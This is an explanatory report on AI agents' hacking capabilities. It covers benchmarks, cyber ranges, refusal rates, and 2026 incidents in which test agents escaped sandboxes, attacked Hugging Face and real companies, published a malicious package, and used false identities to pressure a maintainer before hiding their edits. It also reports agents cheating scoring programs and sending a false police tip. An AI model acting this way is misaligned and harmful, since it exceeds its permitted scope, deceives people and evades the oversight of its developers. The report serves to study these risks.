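When Fang and colleagues removed both the documents and the detailed instructions from the agent, its success rate fell to 13%. Removing either one left GPT-4 unable to exploit any of the hard flaws, and removing the documents lowered the success rate more. Newer models seem to depend less on such material, judging by Peng and colleagues' results with knowledge libraries.

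Fang and colleagues never tested the agent without the browser. They reasoned that it needed its tools to interact with a website at all, so it made no sense to remove them. That is true of the tools as a group, but the terminal could already send web requests, so the researchers could have removed only the browser and measured the difference. Several of the flaws were on the server, where plain requests might have been enough. The study therefore shows what GPT-4 could do with a browser, a terminal and an interpreter together, but not how much the browser contributed.

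The researchers also tried the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and possibly unmaintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. They estimated the cost at $9.81 per website, including failed attempts, compared with roughly $80 for a human analyst.

### Web-exploitation scores in 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks use harder targets. *CVE-Bench* (2025), for instance, tests agents on known vulnerabilities in real web applications, such as online shops and mail servers. In its hardest setting, the agent gets only a description of the task and must find the flaw itself.

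*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of agents that control a whole screen. It tested six models on 36 web challenges from existing capture-the-flag collections, giving them a Linux desktop with a browser and more than 20 security programs. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four (11.1%). The newer Claude Sonnet 4 and the two open models solved none.

Ren and colleagues tested the models with screenshots alone, with screenshots plus the accessibility tree, and with screenshots that had marked regions. Success rates did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that planning, reasoning and the use of security tools limited the agents more than perception did. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is weak. The six models together had seven successes with screenshots alone, seven with the accessibility tree added and six with marked regions,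 so only a very large difference could have shown up.

The study also didn't test the same models with only a terminal, so the low scores don't show that working through a screen makes an agent worse. The limit of 30 actions per challenge probably contributed to those scores. When Ren and colleagues allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet more steps, it solved two more challenges, which raised its success rate by 5.6 percentage points. All six models are now old.

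Agents that mainly write code do much better on web challenges. Dhakal and colleagues ran three general coding agents on the XBOW benchmark, the same 104 web challenges that Deng and colleagues used, without adding browser-based checking or security-specific planning or memory. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 70 challenges (67%) with GPT-5 on each of two passes. It solved 81 at least once and 59 both times. Each pass cost about $28, or 27 cents per challenge. Newer models in the same agent did substantially better.

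Their paper also describes an agent called AWE that does check its exploits in a browser. AWE solved fewer XBOW challenges overall than a system called MAPTA but did better on some kinds of injection attack, in which the attacker gets an application to treat input as code. This is consistent with browsers helping with particular flaws. But AWE ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA on GPT-5, so the difference could come from the models or from other parts of the two systems.

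Scores fall sharply when the target is a full-sized application. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, including the publishing software WordPress. Eighteen were zero-days, meaning they had not been made public, and 56 were already public. The researchers planted the other 36 deep inside the applications, so an agent had to reach the right part of the program before it could attack. In one WordPress case, the agent had to get into the administration area and find a particular function.

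The best system, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, found and exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt when given only the address of each application and up to 150 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 14.5%, and the weakest of the six systems exploited 3%. Results varied a lot between runs, and GPT-5.5 exploited 31 flaws (28.2%) at least once in three attempts but only 17 of them more than once. Agents earned credit only for flaws on the researchers' list, so the scores leave out other real flaws they found during the tests, including a previously unknown one in the image-generation program ComfyUI.

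Most failures came from incomplete exploration. The agents tended to stay on obvious pages and miss those that appear only during use of the application. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Conventional scanners have long had the same problem.

The agents mostly used Python scripts and a command-line program for sending web requests, although a browser seems well suited to this task. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used a tool for discovering hidden pages. Liu and colleagues did not compare agents with and without a browser, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much agents might gain from better exploration. When they told the agents which addresses contained flaws, success rose by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Exploring with a browser would probably help less, because the agent would still have to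 tell the vulnerable pages from the many sound ones. When they also revealed the type of flaw, GPT-5.5 still succeeded on only 33% of the flaws.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no longer the strongest models, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show large gains over Claude Opus 5 on several hacking tests. But those tests involve flaws in software such as browsers and operating systems, and the gains may not carry over to websites.

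### Refusing in chat and refusing with tools

A model may score low because it lacks the skill for an attack or because it refuses to try. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark of harmful tasks for web agents, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer tasks than other models, partly because it refused 57.6% of the direct requests. Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open model, rarely refused, even when the wording was openly abusive. These refusal rates do not show how the same models would respond in chat, where most safety training takes place.

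*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) makes that comparison for tool calls in general, although not for browsers specifically. The researchers gave five models 384 harmful requests each, in chat and in matched versions with tools. They then looked only at the requests a model had refused in chat and calculated

share of refusals that failed to carry over = refused in chat but followed by an unsafe tool call ÷ all refused in chat

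Without this restriction on the count, a model that seldom refuses anything would appear to have a problem specific to tools when its problem is more general. Refusal rates in chat ranged from 44% for Mistral-7B to 76% for Llama-3.1-70B, and all five models made unsafe tool calls on a substantial share of the requests they had refused in chat. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, altered the size of the gap but did not close it.

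One likely reason is that safety training usually teaches a model to refuse in its written answer, and a tool call is a different kind of output. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that a model can write a refusal while calling the tool. The researchers then trained models on written refusals alone. The rate at which harmful requests led to a tool call fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and both models still made nearly all the harmless calls. Other models did not show a clean improvement, and each result comes from a single training run, so this training may help but is not a dependable fix.

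The task may also make a model more likely to comply. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), refusal rates fell on four benchmarks when small open models could look up outside information, including on the web. The suggested explanation is that instructions to search, fetch and summarise direct the model towards finishing the job. Adding safety instructions restored some refusals. These agents retrieved text and did not operate websites, so the result is only indirect evidence about browser control.

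The most direct evidence about graphical control comes from Anthropic's own tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February, describes "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in graphical computer-use settings for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In a small pilot, an automated auditor posed as a user and gave the model a sandboxed desktop with office programs. The auditor was able to elicit kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.6 filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making a chemical weapon in one case, and in another it helped with bookkeeping for what was strongly implied to be a violent criminal gang.

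Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective in graphical settings. It published no rates from the pilot, and neither of its published examples involved hacking. The auditor could also place files on the desktop to make a scenario more convincing, which may explain part of the difference from chat. A separate Anthropic report on sabotage risks repeats the finding in wording taken from the system card, so it adds no new evidence.

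The same system card reports a larger test with less alarming results. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks and tools for controlling a desktop and typing commands. The tasks involved surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse of online services. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused about 88% of them. A fixed list of tasks is easier to refuse than requests from an auditor that changes its approach, which may be why the pilot found problems that this test did not.

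Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports results for newer models on 112 tasks in the same three areas:

| Model | Malicious computer-use tasks refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.68% | February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.08% | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.39% | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.34% | February 2026 |
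| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% | September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% | September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.71% | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% | September 2026 |

Opus 5 refused more often than the two older Opus models, but Mythos 5.1, which is better at hacking than Opus 5, refused slightly less often than they did. Mythos 5.1 refused nine fewer of the 112 tasks than Opus 5. Anthropic ran the September tests without the extra safeguards in its products, which include a filter that can block a browser action before it happens. The test has no chat version, so we can't tell from it whether the weakness in graphical settings has gone away.

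Models also refuse at different rates depending on the tools and the request. On 61 malicious requests made through Claude Code, such as writing malware, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% and Opus 5 refused 83.6%, reversing the order of the two models. Mythos 5.1 also helped with 98.4% of a matching set of permitted security requests, which included testing websites for vulnerabilities. An attacker may pass off an intrusion as authorised testing, which the model is supposed to help with.

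## How far do connected models get through a simulated attack?

A flaw in a website usually gives an intruder only a foothold. Most of an intrusion comes after that, and standalone challenges hardly test these later steps, so evaluators now also use simulated networks called cyber ranges. As of March 2026, the best run on the main range of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had completed 22 of 32 steps. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, though nobody was defending it.

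### Why evaluators moved to whole networks

Single challenges were becoming too easy to be useful for comparing good models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 93% on Cybench on the first try.

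Testing models on separate challenges can also hide a weakness. *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

AISI built two ranges to test this. The Last Ones is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections partly closed off from each other. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs machinery in factories and power plants. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could get in from outside.

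Evaluators report the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. The steps are not equally hard. In the March study, 22 steps corresponded to about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need, so the last ten steps held more than half the work. The steps also form a chain, so a model that gets stuck on one never attempts the later ones. Mythos Preview at first failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so that failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A model may get stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and AISI notes that the step counts don't show which.

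The score also depends on the token budget and on the tools supplied, as the Incalmo results showed. AISI's range comparisons vary the model or the budget, so they don't measure what the tools contribute.

### What more tokens buy

In the March study, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. Raising the same model's budget to 100 million tokens, which an attacker could do with money but no particular skill, improved performance by up to 59%.

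Performance rose log-linearly with the budget, roughly as

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b differ from model to model. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds the same number of steps, b. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so its b is about 6, and doubling the budget adds just under two steps. If the pattern continued, finishing all 32 steps would take nearly 400 times as many tokens again. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so that would cost more than $30,000. Nothing guarantees that the line stays straight that far, but the sum shows why a better model can matter more than a bigger budget.

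In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens each, and completed 22 steps on average. No run in the March study had completed more than 22 steps.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily produce this gap, so the results don't establish that Mythos Preview was better on that range. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, and the models in the March study had averaged at most 1.4 of its seven steps.

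### The trend in task length

AISI also estimates how long a task each model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take, using a set of narrower tasks separate from the ranges. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task and the same kind of simple harness, so the trend reflects changes in the models.

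In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so the first estimate implies 2.8-fold annual growth and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. METR, a non-profit, measures the same thing for software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period.

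The recent end of the curve is much less certain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find its limit. AISI also deliberately set the token cap low. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

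### Was Mythos a jump?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, some observers suspected that the ability was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's ranges, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

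Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The index may slightly understate Mythos Preview's ability. It uses average steps on the ranges, and AISI published no average for Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI left out the three completions there.

The evidence on finding new flaws was harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave the model to companies to secure their own software. But that programme also included up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

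One case in Epoch AI's review controls better for search effort. Several AI scanners had already scanned curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploitation was large, but that the model's advantage in discovery was probably more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

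### A chatbot and an agent on the same challenges

A model's score on a range doesn't show how much it would help an unskilled person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on this from RAND, an American research organisation. The evidence comes from a study with human participants and a later test of agents on the same capture-the-flag challenges.

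The participants included novices and technically skilled people, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and could consult the leading models of August 2025 as chatbots. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when programs hung.

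This comparison between advice and action can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the models, because both changed. Claude Code could run its own commands, and it also used models that were months newer than the chatbots. A cleaner experiment would give one group the newer models as chatbots, or put the older ones into Claude Code. In addition, one model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money and may have made its results look better.

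The cause hardly matters to a company with unpatched machines, because someone who could not have solved these challenges with a chatbot in 2025 could have an agent solve them in 2026. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

Few tests on whole networks vary only the software around the model. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the American consultancy Booz Allen, ranks models by how far they get through a live Windows network, and it scores them from network traffic and system logs rather than their own accounts of success. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, adding inexpensive software removed the differences between the models. The Next Web also notes that the report contains a sales pitch, but the choice of model mattered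 little with Incalmo too.

### Ranges with no planted route

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted attack path. When evaluators plant a path, an agent can keep looking until it finds it, but in Zero Energy there is no guarantee that one exists. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

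AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in the range's first use, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be far above anything in the May results. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

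The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. It suggests that withholding ready-made attack programs may not hold such a model back for long, although the model still needs some way to run the code it writes.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively began as intruders with a foothold. The next version will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those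 that start inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The agents had no internet access. In an earlier evaluation, agents with internet access had acted against real people, after which AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

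Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar improvement. Across ten multi-stage attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. On a separate set of 226 tasks, which used current real-world software and devices with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any tasks in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra had no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

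In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models, which anyone can download, 4 to 7 months behind the most capable models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had, for an estimated $46 per run instead of $85. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concluded from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a later open model, that a few closed models were no longer the only ones that could break into a weakly defended company network unaided.

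In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi finished a harder version once, and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into another target, Zero Energy. Each of Kimi's successes cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks even though AISI had done nothing to remove its safeguards.

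### What happens when someone is defending?

AISI's results do not show whether a security team would have stopped the agent. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching and responding. The Last Ones did not even penalise the agent for actions that would set off an alarm.

The chance of being detected could matter a great deal over a long attack. Suppose a run takes 100 actions, and each has a 1% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The agent would finish undetected only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the chance per action were 0.1%, it would finish undetected 90% of the time. The same agent could therefore be a serious threat or a fairly minor one, depending on how detectable its actions are and how closely defenders are watching. The NCSC judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

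Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the objection by running an attacking agent against the same networks with and without a second agent defending them. Two of the networks, one of 6 machines and one of 30, came from MHBench, the collection built to test Incalmo. The attacker captured all the flags on both when there was no defender, and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence exercise, adding a defender reduced the number of machines the attacker controlled from all 16 to none. A defender helped less in a simulation of a large company, where the attacker advanced at a third of the speed it reached without a defender and gained control of 45% fewer machines.

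Part of the benefit probably came from repairs, since the defenders could harden machines during the attack as well as watch for intruders. In one arrangement, a single defender had full control of every machine on the network. Real administrators can have that much control too, but they have to keep the company running while they use it. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. Some worked for the company that ran the military and corporate exercises, and others worked for the developer of alias2-mini, a small defensive model in the test.

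That model's results also show that detecting an attack isn't enough. In the large-company simulation, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't replace the compromised passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

In the network part of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that agents could alter their attack code to get past the protective software on a machine, but they still left warning signs and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in.

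The one direct comparison of stealth found almost no difference between a newer model and an older one, though newer models may still be stealthier. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra's success rate on Irregular's separate multi-stage scenarios was more than double Sol's. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy would be a natural place to add these first, because the Astra models took a median of 15 to 43 hours to get through it, which would give a security team a long time to notice them.

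## What happened when test agents reached the live internet?

In 2026, agents taking part in hacking tests attacked real companies and people unconnected to the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed the cases between July and October. All of the agents had been told to break into something, but nobody had told them to attack these companies or people.

### Why connect a test to the internet?

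AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says test agents were given internet access because they needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would have it too. A test without internet access could miss some of what a model can do. Evaluators also often switch off the developer's misuse classifiers, the automated filters that block prohibited requests or actions, because a hacking test with them on might measure the filters instead of the model.

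Together, these choices leave little to stop the agent from reaching other people's computers. An agent that gets stuck may attack the wrong target. It may also search online for the answer, which makes its score unreliable even if nobody is harmed. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it acknowledged that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

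OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult exploitation tasks, inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments). In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the network was supposed to allow them only to install software packages. The agents were also supposed to work separately.

Test agents reached the open internet by using previously unknown flaws, and they left messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They made repairs and resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again.

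The agents searched for ExploitGym solutions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts on other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

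*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. The effort was pointless because, OpenAI explains, its version of the test did not include a second check the agents had read about, on how they obtained the answer. OpenAI also chose the dates for the outside inquiry, so it did not cover the first unintended access in May.

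OpenAI restricted access to the model responsible for most of the activity, paused some training and began moving risky work into stronger sandboxes with more barriers to the internet. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is tested with tools, OpenAI now requires monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

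### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and were told they had none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, left the connection open.

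In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. When Anthropic published its account, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

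Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the probability that a connected agent will attack a stranger, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained access. An agent making progress on its assigned target had little reason to look elsewhere. The review also missed a January case involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

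Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July. By the end of August it had resumed them with a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organisations should normally provide no internet access, verify this before every test and monitor each run as it happens. They should also confirm that the task is solvable and tell the model which targets are in scope. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because telling the model that it has no internet access may turn out to be false.

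### AISI's open connection

AISI intentionally gave its agents open internet access. It ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs, with the providers' classifiers turned off. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

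Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate cases of a model going out of bounds by itself.

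AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Internet access used to be standard for hacking tests, but AISI's evaluators must now justify it each time.

### Anthropic's September reassessment

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the July judgement on 9 September. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their written reasoning.

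The new report identifies two problems with the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

The clearest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence.

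Telling the model directly that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminders about which systems were in scope soon lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns separated them.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. In one test, an automated auditor gave the models hacking tasks they could solve only by leaving the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In another test, the models had coding tasks they could not complete without probing or breaking out of the sandbox.

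| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 over 150 runs of the hacking test, as Anthropic emphasises, but neither did better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, both of which had been involved in real incidents. The improvement in sandbox escapes is more convincing. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the company's own chart.

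These percentages don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly, that the environment or the people in it were fake. Because the results depend on how the auditor works, Anthropic warns against using them for fine comparisons between models.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

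Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder behaviour in a wider range of work. The agents were often supposed to use the live web. In some cases Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or obtained data that should have required a token or a fee. In others it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

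Anthropic said the effects were minimal and considered the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. However, one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The report also says that Anthropic considers its alignment training insufficient so far for search and computer use. The weakness in graphical settings that Anthropic reported in February may therefore extend to ordinary browsing, though the two findings come from different kinds of test.

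In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов, the suspension will last until the company is confident it can monitor and control its agents.

### Why did the agents go out of bounds?

Misconfiguration explains how the agents in Anthropic's hacking tests reached real companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the industry's problem is poorly controlled test environments, not escaping models. That fits Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's agents did escape, and AISI's network was working as designed.

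Hard or impossible tasks played a part in all three organisations' incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

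Some agents had no working way to give up. In Anthropic's January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried seven more times during the run, in which it also attacked an outside system. When Anthropic reran the internal research model with a working way to abandon a broken task, the model abandoned it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

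Unclear instructions seem to account for much of what Opus 4.7 did. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. In reruns from the original record, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was limited to reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

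The models' dispositions matter too, because clearer evidence that changed one model's behaviour had little effect on another's. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but one decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward accepting that a task is blocked. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. A later version trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

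Anthropic had drawn some comfort from the research model that stopped by itself. When researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further block of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

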